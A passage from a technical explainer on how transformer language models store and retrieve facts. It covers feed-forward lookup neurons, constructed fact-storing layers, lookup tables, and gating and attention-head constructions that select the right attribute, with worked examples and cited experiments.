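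They found three stages. Attention in the first two layers roughly adds the parts of the name together at its last token. The next five feed-forward layers turn the sum into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team replaced the attention outputs in layers after the first two with their averages and read the sport after the fifth of those feed-forward layers. This simplified model still got about 85 percent of the athletes right, so feed-forward layers do most of the lookup in this case.

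The simplest explanation would be neurons of the form ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), each perhaps shared by several athletes, that write everything the model knows about a person in one step. Google DeepMind tested this in three ways, and it failed each time:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model's predictions worse, so later layers build on the results of earlier ones.
- The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
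- To measure how far a neuron acts as a pair detector, the team took its activation for the full name, subtracted its activations for names that share only the first or only the last part, and added its activation for names that share neither. The result is 0 for any linear function and 0.5 for the France neuron above. In neurons that directly affect the sport, typically only 23 percent of this excess came from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Earlier layers had already supplied the rest.

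The team's second hypothesis was "hash and lookup". The contradiction in the births and deaths example also arises for a neuron whose input is a plain sum of name parts. If the neuron is active for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, it must also be active for Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan, because both pairs of names have the same total. Early layers could avoid this by scrambling each full name, as a hash function does in software, into its own code that is almost at right angles to the code of any other name. A later neuron could then respond to any list of people, such as all baseball players.

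The strict version of this hypothesis also failed. The layers produced larger outputs for names the model knew, whereas pure scrambling would have treated known and unknown names alike. The sport also became readable gradually, with one larger jump between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure scrambling would have kept it unreadable until the lookup began. A looser version fits better, since most of the layers went 60 to 70 percent of the way towards completely breaking the additive structure of names. Layer 5 contains a neuron that is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But this neuron also responds to unrelated text, such as the heading "External Links" on Wikipedia.

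Google DeepMind's team thought they had mostly failed to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. Their negative result concerns how the layers store these facts, so it does not weaken the evidence that they do store them. It also does not rule out single neurons that combine a country with a relation, because it concerns the parts of a name.

### Building a layer that stores facts

Other researchers have instead calculated weights that store a given list of facts. If each of F facts has one of V possible answers, there are V^F possible lists, so a layer that can store any of them needs at least on the order of F·log V parameters, assuming a fixed number of bits per parameter. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) came close to this limit in theory, but its guarantee allows an extra factor of log¹¹ V, which is about 13 billion for 4,096 answers.

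Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, remove the extra factor by dividing the layer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each question into a short numerical code for its answer, and the decoder turns the code into a vector for the stream. A companion post by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, explains the encoder with inputs that contain 1 in one place and −1 in another. Let France be the 1 and capital the −1, and suppose that the first number in the code should be 7 for France's capital and 2 for its language. One gated neuron is enough for both:

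1. The gate reads the France entry and gives ReLU(1) = 1. The gates of all other neurons give 0.
2. The neuron's second input vector has −7 at capital and −2 at language, so its reading is (−7)·(−1) = 7.
3. The product is 1·7 = 7. If the relation were language, it would be 2.

The gate selects France's row in the table of facts, and the linear reading selects the column. A single neuron can therefore hold one number for each of France's relations, and more copies of the encoder supply the other numbers in the code. For less tidy inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random. The output is then linear in the other weights, so they find those by solving a system of equations.

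The code can be short because the layer only has to make Paris score higher than every other answer, not reproduce the vector for Paris exactly. The decoder is a random matrix, and random matrices roughly preserve dot products, so the code's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

This assumes that the answers' vectors are well separated. If one answer's vector is v and another's is 2v, for instance, writing v selects the second answer, because the dot product of v with 2v is twice that of v with itself. To select the first, the layer must write −v. Dugan and colleagues measure the separation with a quantity they call decodability, which explained more than 97 percent of the variation in how large a layer had to be, both for layers they constructed and for layers they trained.

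Their layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the 2024 construction. Layers trained in the usual way needed about 20 times fewer than theirs, or about 4 times fewer when they also trained the encoder and decoder. Their construction thus matches how storage grows with size, but it uses more parameters than trained layers do.

### Squared similarity and the decoding margin

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. Each neuron takes two random linear readings of the input and multiplies them. The output matrix is a sum with one term per fact, which links the neurons' activations for the question to the vector for the answer. No training is necessary. When a question comes in, the layer returns a weighted sum of all stored answers, and each answer's weight is approximately the square of the similarity between its question and the current one.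 (The name comes from Hebbian memory, an older model that stores pairs of vectors in this way but without the squaring.)

The example of births and deaths shows why squaring matters. Let each question's vector be the sum of a person direction and an event direction, scaled to length one. Suppose we ask where A was born.

| Stored fact | Answer | Similarity | Squared similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
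| A, born | Paris | 1 | 1 |
| A, died | London | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, born | London | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, died | Paris | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for Paris** | | **1** | **1** |
| **Total for London** | | **1** | **0.5** |

With plain similarity, the two cities tie, as they must according to the proof about sums. With squared similarity, Paris scores 0.5 higher than the other city, and by symmetry the other three questions also get the right answer.

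Garcia and colleagues call this lead the decoding margin and split it into two parts. The signal is what the matching fact contributes, here 1. The cross-talk is what all the other facts contribute, here −0.5. For F facts, m neurons and vectors of dimension d that point in random directions, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

1 − C·√(F·log F / (m·d))

where C is a constant. The number of parameters is proportional to m·d, so it must grow in step with F·log F to keep the margin the same. Going from 10,000 facts to a million takes 150 times as many parameters. This matches the limit from counting when there are as many answers as facts. If the vectors cluster, as they do in real language models, the layer has to be larger.

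Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of this type, after a correction for correlations between its neurons. The equivalence holds for almost any sufficiently varied set of examples, whether or not the layer learned to store them, so the result is less informative about trained models than it sounds.

### Noisy queries

The input to a feed-forward layer is never perfectly clean, because attention mixes in information from other words. A small amount of this doesn't change which neuron switches on. If the input contains France and capital at 0.9 each and Japan at 0.4, the France neuron has an activation of 0.3 and the Japan neuron stays off. If Japan is at 0.7 instead, the Japan neuron also switches on slightly.

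Garcia and colleagues measured the effect with a task in which a key word appears among meaningless tokens and the model must produce the matching answer at the end. They trained a block with only attention, froze it and inserted a fact-storing layer. On its own, such a layer recalls every fact once its smallest margin is above zero, but the complete block needed a clearly larger margin to become accurate. Adding more meaningless tokens made the queries noisier.

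Garcia, Liu and colleagues, summarizing their work in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, put the tolerable noise at around √(d/(F·log F)). At a fixed dimension, a layer with a million facts therefore tolerates about one-twelfth as much noise as one with 10,000. Dugan and colleagues observed a similar tradeoff. Rescaling the answers' vectors to spread them more evenly cut the number of parameters needed by a factor of up to 32, but the resulting layers were more sensitive to small changes in their input and harder for a transformer to use.

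### Replacing the whole layer

If all facts are in one layer, replacing that layer should replace the facts. Garcia and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer that had learned to name each book's author. They trained a new feed-forward layer on a list with 10 percent of the facts changed, then swapped it in without adjusting anything else. The resulting model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines changed facts, unchanged facts and rephrased questions. AlphaEdit, the best existing method for editing weights in place, scored 0.550. Swapping the layer raised perplexity on the rest of the text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, by only 2 percent.

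Swapping layers is easier in this setup because the transformer was trained from the start to take its facts from a separate, frozen layer. Pretrained models spread their knowledge over many layers, and perhaps over attention weights too, so they have no single layer to replace.

### Explicit lookup tables

A more direct solution is to give the model an actual table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, adds a module called Engram at two of a model's 30 layers. At each position, the module takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Eight hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers, and the module joins those rows into one vector e.

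In "The capital of France is", the last three tokens at the position of "France" are "capital of France". A table could therefore store Paris under exactly this phrase. "France's capital" would lead to different rows, however, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row by accident. The module therefore compares what it has retrieved with the stream vector h, which already contains information from the wider context:

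gate = sigmoid(h·k/√d), where k = W_K·e

The module scales h and k to the same length before applying the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With 2,560 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between h and k opens the gate to 0.99, and a similarity of −0.1 nearly closes it, to 0.01. The module multiplies W_V·e by the gate and, after a small adjustment, adds the result to the stream. In the trained model, the gate opened most at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales".

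The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows before the model reaches the layer. Even a table with 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed a model down by less than 3 percent.

To test what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues switched off its output in a trained model with 27 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. The model kept 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and at most 44 percent on other tests of factual knowledge. On reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81 to 93 percent.

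Part of the drop may come from running the model in a state that never occurred in training. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of the same size with additional feed-forward networks instead of the table. It scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the intact model with the table. Ordinary feed-forward layers can therefore store almost as many of these facts, but a model that has a table learns to keep many of them in the table.

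## How can a feed-forward layer pick out an answer that is already in the stream?

The France neuron supplies Paris from its own output vector. On Hacker News, krackers asked how a network could keep the right answer that is already in a vector and suppress the wrong ones alongside it. Ravfogel and colleagues show how a small feed-forward layer can do this.

In their construction, the mixture comes from the subject. The vector for "France" would hold France's capital, language and currency, and the feed-forward layer lets through only the part that matches the relation. This vector doesn't contain Tokyo, so fetching it already selects by subject, and the layer only has to select by relation.

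### One block per relation

The task has N subjects and R relations, and each relation randomly matches the subjects one-to-one with the same N attributes. Plain addition fails on some of these facts, as the proof about sums showed. Ravfogel and colleagues build the vectors as follows:

1. Each attribute gets a code of 1s and −1s with 6·log₂ N entries. For 4,096 attributes, that makes 72 entries. The dot product of a code with itself is then 72, and with any other code at most 54.
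2. A subject's vector lists the codes of its R attributes in a fixed order, one block per relation, and ends with a zero.
3. A relation's vector contains only zeros, except for the last entry, which holds the relation's number j.
4. An answer's vector has the attribute's code in the first block and zeros elsewhere.

Attention adds the subject and relation vectors, as in the construction without a feed-forward layer. The sum consists of the subject's blocks followed by the number j.

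The vectors have 6R·log₂ N + 1 entries, where R is the number of relations and N is the number of subjects. Their dimension is therefore O(R log N), growing linearly with R but only logarithmically with N. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, they have 1,153 entries. Doubling the number of subjects would add 6 entries to each of the 16 blocks, or 96 in all.

### The gate

For each block ℓ, the layer computes a penalty from the relation's number:

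penalty = 2·(ReLU(ℓ − j) + ReLU(j − ℓ))

This is twice the distance between ℓ and j, so it equals 0 for the block that the relation names and at least 2 for every other block. Each entry v of the block then becomes

ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty)

If the penalty is 0, the result is v. (The second ReLU is needed for entries of −1, which the first would turn into 0.) If the penalty is 2 or more, both ReLUs receive a negative number, because v is always 1 or −1, and the result is 0. The layer then adds up all the blocks, only one of which is nonzero.

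Person A, from the earlier example, was born in Paris and died in London. We give Paris the code (+1, −1) and London the code (−1, −1), and we number "born" as relation 1 and "died" as relation 2. When the question is where A was born, attention produces the vector (+1, −1, −1, −1, 1).

| Block | Penalty | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Paris) | 2·0 = 0 | ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) = 1 | ReLU(−1) − ReLU(1) = −1 |
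| 2 (London) | 2·1 = 2 | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(−1) = 0 |

The sum of the two blocks is (+1, −1). Its dot product with Paris is 2 and with London 0, so the answer is Paris. For "died", the penalties swap and the answer is London. Person B's vector has the same two blocks in the opposite order, so the same gate works for all four questions. Without the gate, the blocks would add up to (0, −2) for both people and both relations, and Paris and London would tie.

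The proof leaves two gaps between this gate and a real transformer. One is that the layer must finish computing the penalties before it can subtract them, which takes two rounds of ReLUs, and a transformer's feed-forward layer has only one. Another of the constructions by Ravfogel and colleagues, designed for questions with several steps, manages the selection in a single round. It writes attributes and relation numbers in binary, with one neuron for each bit of each block:

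activation = ReLU(bit − D)

Here D is the number of binary digits in which the block's relation number differs from the requested one. For each block, D is a linear function of the requested relation's digits plus a constant, so the first matrix and a bias can compute it. When the relations match, D is 0 and the bit passes through. Otherwise the neuron subtracts at least 1 from the bit and outputs 0.

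The proof also treats the layer's output as the final vector, whereas a standard transformer adds that output to the blocks already in the stream. For the question of where A died, the first block still contains Paris, (+1, −1). Adding London, (−1, −1), gives (0, −2), which is the old tie between the two cities. If the layer writes London three times as strongly, the sum is (−2, −4), which has a dot product of 6 with London and 2 with Paris. The layer therefore doesn't have to erase the wrong answer if it writes the right one strongly enough.

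### Multiplication instead of a penalty

A SwiGLU neuron can do the same job more directly, since it multiplies two readings of the stream. Suppose that each relation has its own direction instead of a number. For one entry v in the "born" block, let a neuron's gate vector be four times the "born" direction, and let its input vector read v. Its activation is then

Swish(4)·v ≈ 3.93·v if the relation is "born"

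Swish(0)·v = 0 if it is "died"

An output weight of 1/3.93 turns the first result back into v. Each entry needs only one neuron, because the product keeps the sign of v.

The two gates fail in different ways. Subtracting a penalty removes an entry only if the penalty is at least as large. If a block contained a 3, a penalty of 2 would let 1 through. Multiplying by zero removes entries of any size, but the gate's reading is exactly zero only if the relations' directions are at right angles. If the dot product between "born" and "died" were 0.1, a question about "died" would give the "born" gate a reading of 0.4. Swish(0.4) is about 0.24, so 6 percent of the wrong block would get through.

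The multiplication is the essential part here, not the Swish function. Shazeer also tested a bilinear layer, which multiplies the two readings without Swish, and it achieved about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Model families with SwiGLU, which include PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), therefore have neurons that could work this way, though this does not show that they do. The artificial models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with no separate gate.

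### Facts in the vectors or in the weights

A layer full of France neurons is a lookup table with the facts in its weights. The selecting layer contains only a rule for finding block j, and the facts are in the subjects' vectors.

| | Lookup, one neuron per fact | Selection, one neuron per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the facts | feed-forward weights | subjects' vectors |
| Neurons for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations | 65,536 | 192 |
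| Neurons for 1,048,576 subjects and 16 relations | 16.8 million | 320 |
| To add a subject | add 16 neurons | add one vector |
| Answer in the stream beforehand | not necessary | necessary |

A lookup that uses one neuron per fact is wasteful, but even the compact designs in the previous section have to grow with the number of facts.

Selection makes the feed-forward layer smaller, though not necessarily the whole model. The 4,096 subject vectors have 1,153 entries each, or 4.7 million numbers in total. Sixteen random one-to-one matchings of 4,096 subjects take about 690,000 bits to specify, and a model that stores them all must keep those bits somewhere. Selection puts them in the embedding table, which every language model has anyway.

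In principle, the same gate could pick Paris out of a vector for "capital" that held every country's capital, which is closer to what krackers had in mind. That vector would need one block per subject, so 4,096 blocks in this task instead of 16. Storing attributes with the subject takes fewer blocks whenever there are fewer relations than subjects.

### Learned and frozen vectors

A construction shows that a solution exists, but training may not find it. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations, with vectors of 32 to 768 dimensions. Attention gave equal weight to every position, as in the proof, though learned attention led to similar results. They ran the experiment once with trainable subject vectors and once with those vectors frozen at their random starting values, so that the facts had to go into the rest of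 the model.

With learned vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to recall every fact, whatever the number of relations, but models with frozen vectors needed 512 for 16 relations. For 16 relations, 128 dimensions come to 8 per relation, compared with 72 in the proof's construction, so the learned solution cannot consist of the same blocks of 1s and −1s.

A second experiment varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations, and searched for the smallest dimension that gave 95 percent accuracy. With learned vectors, the required dimension rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of subjects doubled. With frozen vectors and a feed-forward layer of 64 neurons, it grew about in proportion to the number of subjects. When the layer had four neurons per dimension, the required dimension grew with the square root of the number of subjects, because the number of weights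 in such a layer grows with the square of the dimension.

Part of this difference arises because each new subject adds a row of trainable parameters when the vectors are learned, but none when they are frozen. The scaling shows that training uses these parameters well, but it took other experiments to establish what training stores in them.

### Reading, swapping and replacing attributes

If a subject's vector contains all its attributes in fixed places, a linear map should be able to read them. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from the subject's vector to the vector of the right attribute, then tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. The maps were almost always right when the vectors were learned and had enough dimensions, but did no better than chance on frozen vectors. Because the facts are random, knowing the attributes of some subjects doesn't help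 predict those of others, so the maps can only succeed if the attribute is in the vector and its place is the same for every subject.

The team then used the maps to change single attributes. For a given subject and relation, they calculated the smallest change to the vector that would replace the old attribute with another one. Let A be how often the model's answer for that relation follows the swap, and C how often its answers for the other relations stay the same. Their score is

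selectivity = √(A·C)

A change that overwrote all 16 attributes would have a high A but a C near zero, so it would score close to zero. Selectivity was high in all models with enough dimensions. The scores are slightly inflated because the team tried simplified versions of each map, which contain less noise, and reported the best one for each model.

In the most informative experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts at once. After training, they drew new random matchings for every relation. They then calculated a vector for each subject with the new attributes in the places the maps had identified, and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The model answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy, without retraining. If the layer had stored the old facts, accuracy would have been near chance, which is 0.02 percent. Accuracy did fall to near chance when they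 did the same with models trained with frozen vectors.

In the book experiment by Garcia and colleagues, the transformer was designed to take its facts from the feed-forward layer. Here, that layer could also have stored facts, but training put them in the vectors instead.

### Errors when dimensions are scarce

Models with too few dimensions make mistakes, and the type of mistake is informative. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted the errors of models with 16 relations:

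| Subjects' vectors | Dimensions | Facts right | Errors that name another attribute of the right subject | Errors that name a similar subject's attribute | Median rank of the right answer in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 36 |
| learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 3 |
| learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 2 |
| frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 124 |
| frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 7 |
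| random wrong answers | | | 0.37% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

The 84 percent at 48 dimensions are failures to select by relation, like answering "French" or "euro" when asked for France's capital. Only 2.7 percent have the right relation but the wrong subject, like answering "Tokyo". This second category counts only answers that belong to the ten subjects with the most similar vectors. Without this restriction it would include every error, because each relation uses all 4,096 attributes, so any wrong answer is the right one for some other subject.

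In the 48-dimensional model, the right attribute received 36 percent of the probability, and the subject's 15 other attributes together received 34 percent. So the gate tends to stay partly open for several blocks, as expected with only three dimensions per relation.

At nearly the same accuracy, the share of such errors was more than twice as high with learned vectors as with frozen ones. This difference is better evidence for selection than the errors alone, because models with frozen vectors also make them. With 256 dimensions, those models named another attribute of the right subject in 39 percent of their errors, about a hundred times the chance rate. The squared similarities from the previous section may explain why. In a lookup of that kind, every wrong answer gets 0.25 points from a stored fact with the same relation. The subject's other attributes get another 0.25 from facts with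 the same subject, so they score highest among the wrong answers.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* analyzes a simplified model that learns facts in which each relation has its own set of answers. Partway through training, this model makes the opposite error. It responds only to the relation, so it would answer a question about the capital of France with a random country's capital. Responding only to the relation gives no advantage in Ravfogel and colleagues' task, where all relations share the same possible answers, so the relation alone rules out none of them. Real capitals are more like the facts in the simplified model, since the word "capital" already makes "French" and "euro" less likely answers. The 84 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a language model would confuse France's capital with its currency.

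### Pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for stacked attributes in five pretrained models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-4. Using the language model Claude, they compiled facts about 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, covering 42 relations. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the model's vector at the subject to the unembedding row of the answer's first token. Earlier work had found linear maps for many relations, but with a different target. They then applied each map to new subjects and ranked every token in the vocabulary. At the best layer, the right token came first for 58 to 66 percent of questions about people and 33 to 46 percent of questions about films, depending on the model.

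To check that the results did not depend on Claude's list, they repeated the analysis with three of the models on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They used only facts that each model could demonstrably recall. The maps ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

The answers were already partly readable in the embeddings, but they became clearest between about half and four-fifths of the way through the network. This differs from the construction, where the embedding table supplies the finished blocks. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggest that lookup and selection may both happen. Early and middle layers would look up a subject's attributes and add them to its vector, and the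 relation would then select from the result. They tested what could be read from a subject's vector before the prompt named any relation, using the neutral phrase "is known for" and a readout not fitted to any particular relation. In OLMo-3-7B, the capital was among the top five tokens for 42 percent of 24 countries, but the currency was among them for only 3 percent of 30.

All these results are correlational, so they show that the information is there but not that the model uses it. Another problem, which the random facts did not have, is that names contain hints about nationality, language and religion, so a map may give the right answer for a new person by using hints that the model itself never uses. The same reservation applies to a one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on 184,000 sentences made from their list of facts. It memorized 99.4 percent of the sentences, and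 linear maps found the right answer in its embeddings in 71 percent of cases.

Causal experiments on pretrained models have tested other parts of the process. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) took the vector at the last position of one prompt and patched it into another, for example from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital. At the best layer, the four models applied the new relation to the old subject in 79 to 86 percent of such cases, answering "French" in this example. The relation can therefore determine which of the subject's attributes the model outputs, but the experiment does not show whether attention or a feed-forward layer selects it.

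*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) provides more direct evidence about feed-forward layers. It studies facts that depend on a date, such as who was president of a country in a given year. In four open models, feed-forward layers at the last position used the date to favour the answer that was correct at the time. Attention heads that read from the subject provided a second route, and the models used both routes for most questions. The feed-forward layers here resemble a gate that favours one of several competing answers, except that the choice depends on a date instead of a relation.

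### Real relations and questions with several steps

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out a lot. Their models have one layer, their facts are random, and their relations are arbitrary tokens. In language, the meanings of relations overlap. A country's capital is often also its largest city, so storing the two together could save space in the vector. Many subjects span several tokens, and some facts are far more common in the training text than others. The construction also gives every subject a block for every relation, even though a person's vector doesn't need a "capital" block.

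The size of the residual stream would limit how many relations a literal version of the construction could handle. At 72 dimensions per relation, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions would hold 170 relations and nothing else. At the 8 dimensions per relation that the trained models needed, they would hold about 1,500, but a real stream also has to hold grammar, context and everything else the model keeps track of.

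Questions with several steps make the shortage worse. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" by selection alone, x's vector would need a block for every sequence of two relations, which is 256 blocks for 16 relations. Four steps would need 65,536 blocks. A model can avoid this by writing down the intermediate answer. Once the wife's name is in the text, her vector supplies her 16 attributes, and the same gate can pick out her mother. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models that wrote out each step were almost always right, even with four steps and 16 relations. Models that had to answer directly became much less accurate as the number of steps and relations grew.

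## Could attention do the selecting without feed-forward layers?

An attention head can only average value vectors. In the Hacker News discussion of HenryNdubuaku's post, krackers and Majromax doubted for this reason that attention could single out Paris. But an average can give one vector all the weight, so a head can select a vector if its weights depend on the question.

The proof that sums fail for some facts assumes fixed weights, so it does not cover real attention, whose weights are a nonlinear function of the input. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites this nonlinearity to justify training a small language model without feed-forward layers.

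### A head as a switch

A head's weights always add up to one, so it cannot simply ignore every position. To write nothing, it has to attend to an idle position, one whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head chooses between the subject and such a position. A softmax over two scores depends only on their difference:

weight on the subject = 1 / (1 + e^(idle score − subject score))

Let the idle score always be 5. Let the subject's score be 10 if the last position contains the relation "capital", and 0 otherwise. The weight on the subject is then 0.993 for "capital" and 0.007 for any other relation. Since the value vector still comes from the subject, the head contributes

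weight(relation) · value(subject)

This product depends on subject and relation together, which is what the model with fixed weights lacked.

Attention can select only when it has at least two positions to read. With one position, the softmax has a single score and always gives it a weight of 1. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* that an attention-only network reading a single token is a linear map, apart from one rescaling factor per layer from normalization.

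Trained models seem to use idle positions. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, 46.7 percent of the attention in a 15-billion-parameter model went to the first token of the text, whatever that token was. Researchers call this an attention sink. One explanation is that a head's attention must go somewhere even when there is nothing for the head to retrieve.

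### One head per relation

In the construction where a subject's vector lists its attributes in blocks, a feed-forward layer picked out the right block. Ravfogel and colleagues state that attention can do this alone, with one head for each relation. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, each head handles 72 dimensions, the size of one block. The residual stream needs 1,177 dimensions, only 24 more than with the feed-forward layer.

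The switch above shows how such heads can work. In this task the last token is the relation, and its own vector has zeros where a subject has its blocks, so it can serve as the idle position. The "born" head reads only the first block and attends to the person only if the relation is "born". The "died" head does the same with the second block. With the earlier codes, (+1, −1) for Paris and (−1, −1) for London, the two heads answer all four questions:

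| Question | Weight of the "born" head on the person | Weight of the "died" head on the person | Score of Paris | Score of London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, born | 0.993 | 0.007 | **1.99** | 0.01 |
| A, died | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.01 | **1.99** |
| B, born | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.01 | **1.99** |
| B, died | 0.007 | 0.993 | **1.99** | 0.01 |

Attention has two advantages over the feed-forward gate here. A single attention weight multiplies a whole block, whereas a gated feed-forward layer would need 72 neurons with identical gates. Attention also leaves more than 99 percent of the wrong city behind at the person's position, so the right answer doesn't have to outweigh it.

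### Halving the candidates

A deeper network can manage with two heads per layer if each layer discards half of the candidates. Number four relations in binary: capital 00, language 01, currency 10 and continent 11. France's vector then holds Paris, French, euro and Europe, and a question about the capital takes two layers:

1. In the first layer, one head switches on if the first digit is 0 and copies the first two blocks, Paris and French, to the last position. The other head would copy euro and Europe, but it switches on only if the digit is 1.
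2. In the second layer, both heads read the last position's own vector. One switches on if the second digit is 0 and keeps Paris. The other would keep French, but it attends to an idle token at the start of the text.

Halving takes eight heads over four layers with 16 relations, and 20 heads over ten layers with 1,024. The copies don't require a wider stream, because the 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 surviving blocks fit into the 16 that are empty at the last position. But the heads are wider, because each one in the first layer has to copy eight blocks. Together, the eight heads copy up to 30 blocks, compared with 16 when each relation has its own head. Halving therefore reduces the number of heads but not the number of weights.

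The same procedure solves the problem as krackers posed it. If the vector for "capital" held 195 capitals in separate blocks and the last position contained France's number in binary, eight layers could narrow the list down to Paris.

### Turning neurons into heads

Both constructions assume that the answer is already in a vector somewhere. The France neuron doesn't need this, because it supplies Paris from its own weights. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that a head can do this too. They convert each neuron into a head with a single dimension. If x is the neuron's reading of the stream, the conversion works as follows:

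1. Add a bias token to the text, with a constant vector and a value of zero. Allow the head to attend only to this token and to the current position.
2. Give the bias token a score of −x and the current position a score of 0. The softmax then gives the current position a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
3. Let the value at the current position be x. The head's output is x/(1 + e^(−x)), which is Swish(x).
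4. Multiply the result by the neuron's output vector.

For x = 4, the weight is 0.982 and the activation is 3.93. For x = −4, they are 0.018 and −0.07. A ReLU neuron can be approximated by also multiplying the input by k and dividing the output by k, because Swish(kx)/k approaches ReLU(x) as k grows. With k = 20, the France neuron's activation is 0.49998 when the query is for France's capital and −0.00002 when it is for Japan's capital or France's language. The ReLU version gave 0.5 and 0.

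The value in the third step could also be a different reading, y. The head would then compute y/(1 + e^(−x)), the output of a gated neuron that uses a sigmoid instead of Swish.

The conversion works for every neuron, so it can turn a whole transformer with a suitable activation function into one that has only attention layers. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that in pure attention networks without residual connections, the vectors at all positions soon become multiples of one another. That result does not apply here because the converted transformer still has residual connections, which carry the stream from layer to layer.

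Converting a GPT-3 layer adds one attention head for each neuron, or 49,152 heads, to the 96 it already has. This barely changes the number of parameters, because each new head stores two vectors, as a neuron does. But Huben and Morris expect the computation to become slower. The converted layer replaces one large matrix multiplication with many small operations, and it computes scores for all the other positions and then discards them.

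The restriction to two positions is also unusual, as heads in a language model can normally attend to all earlier positions. Huben and Morris show how to build the restriction into the weights, but this requires an extra dimension for every position in the text and a very large constant added to the scores, more than a billion for GPT-2 by their worst-case estimate. They warn that such a model would train poorly.

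### Persistent memory vectors

The bias token resembles the persistent vectors in the all-attention architecture that Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2019. Each head in that architecture can attend to a set of these learned vectors as well as to the text. Huben and Morris describe the vectors as static, so they are the same for every input.

Such vectors could hold facts directly. Suppose there is one for each combination of subject and relation, and its score is 15 for each part of the question that it matches. For the capital of France, the right vector scores 30. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, 4,110 others match only the subject or only the relation and score 15, and the rest score 0. If the head ignores the text itself, the right vector gets

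1 / (1 + 4,110·e^(−15)) = 99.87%

of the weight. This is almost exactly a one-hot switch. It needs no threshold, because the softmax makes the stored facts compete with each other. But it uses 65,536 persistent vectors, as many as the neurons in the simplest feed-forward lookup.

### Storing facts in attention weights

Attention can also store facts in the matrices that every head already has. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti study prompts in which a subject and a relation appear among meaningless tokens. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if it has either enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights.

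In the version without a feed-forward layer, each head attends only to certain subject and relation tokens. Its value and output matrices turn "France" into the sum of all the model's stored facts about France, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Paris scores highest because it is in both sums, which is called additive recall. The heads do not switch between relations, so the proof assumes that no answer belongs to two relations.

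The feed-forward version needs about as many feed-forward weights as there are facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attention-only version can need far more, because "capital" has to write all the capitals into one vector with enough dimensions to keep them apart. For 195 countries and three relations, one of which has 195 possible answers, the attention-only version uses about 195·198, or 38,610, weights to store 585 facts, ignoring constants and logarithms. It uses weights efficiently only if there are at least as many relations as possible answers to each.

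Trained models were more flexible. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that the number of facts a language model can store grows almost in proportion to its parameters, at about 2 bits per parameter. Nichani and colleagues found the same proportionality in one-layer models with various mixes of attention and feed-forward weights. For a set of 1,024 facts, they could shift parameters between attention and feed-forward layers and keep accuracy near 100 percent, provided that enough attention weights remained to find the subject and the relation. The answers to different relations did not overlap in these experiments either, so the models never had to solve the births and deaths problem.

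### Language models trained without feed-forward layers

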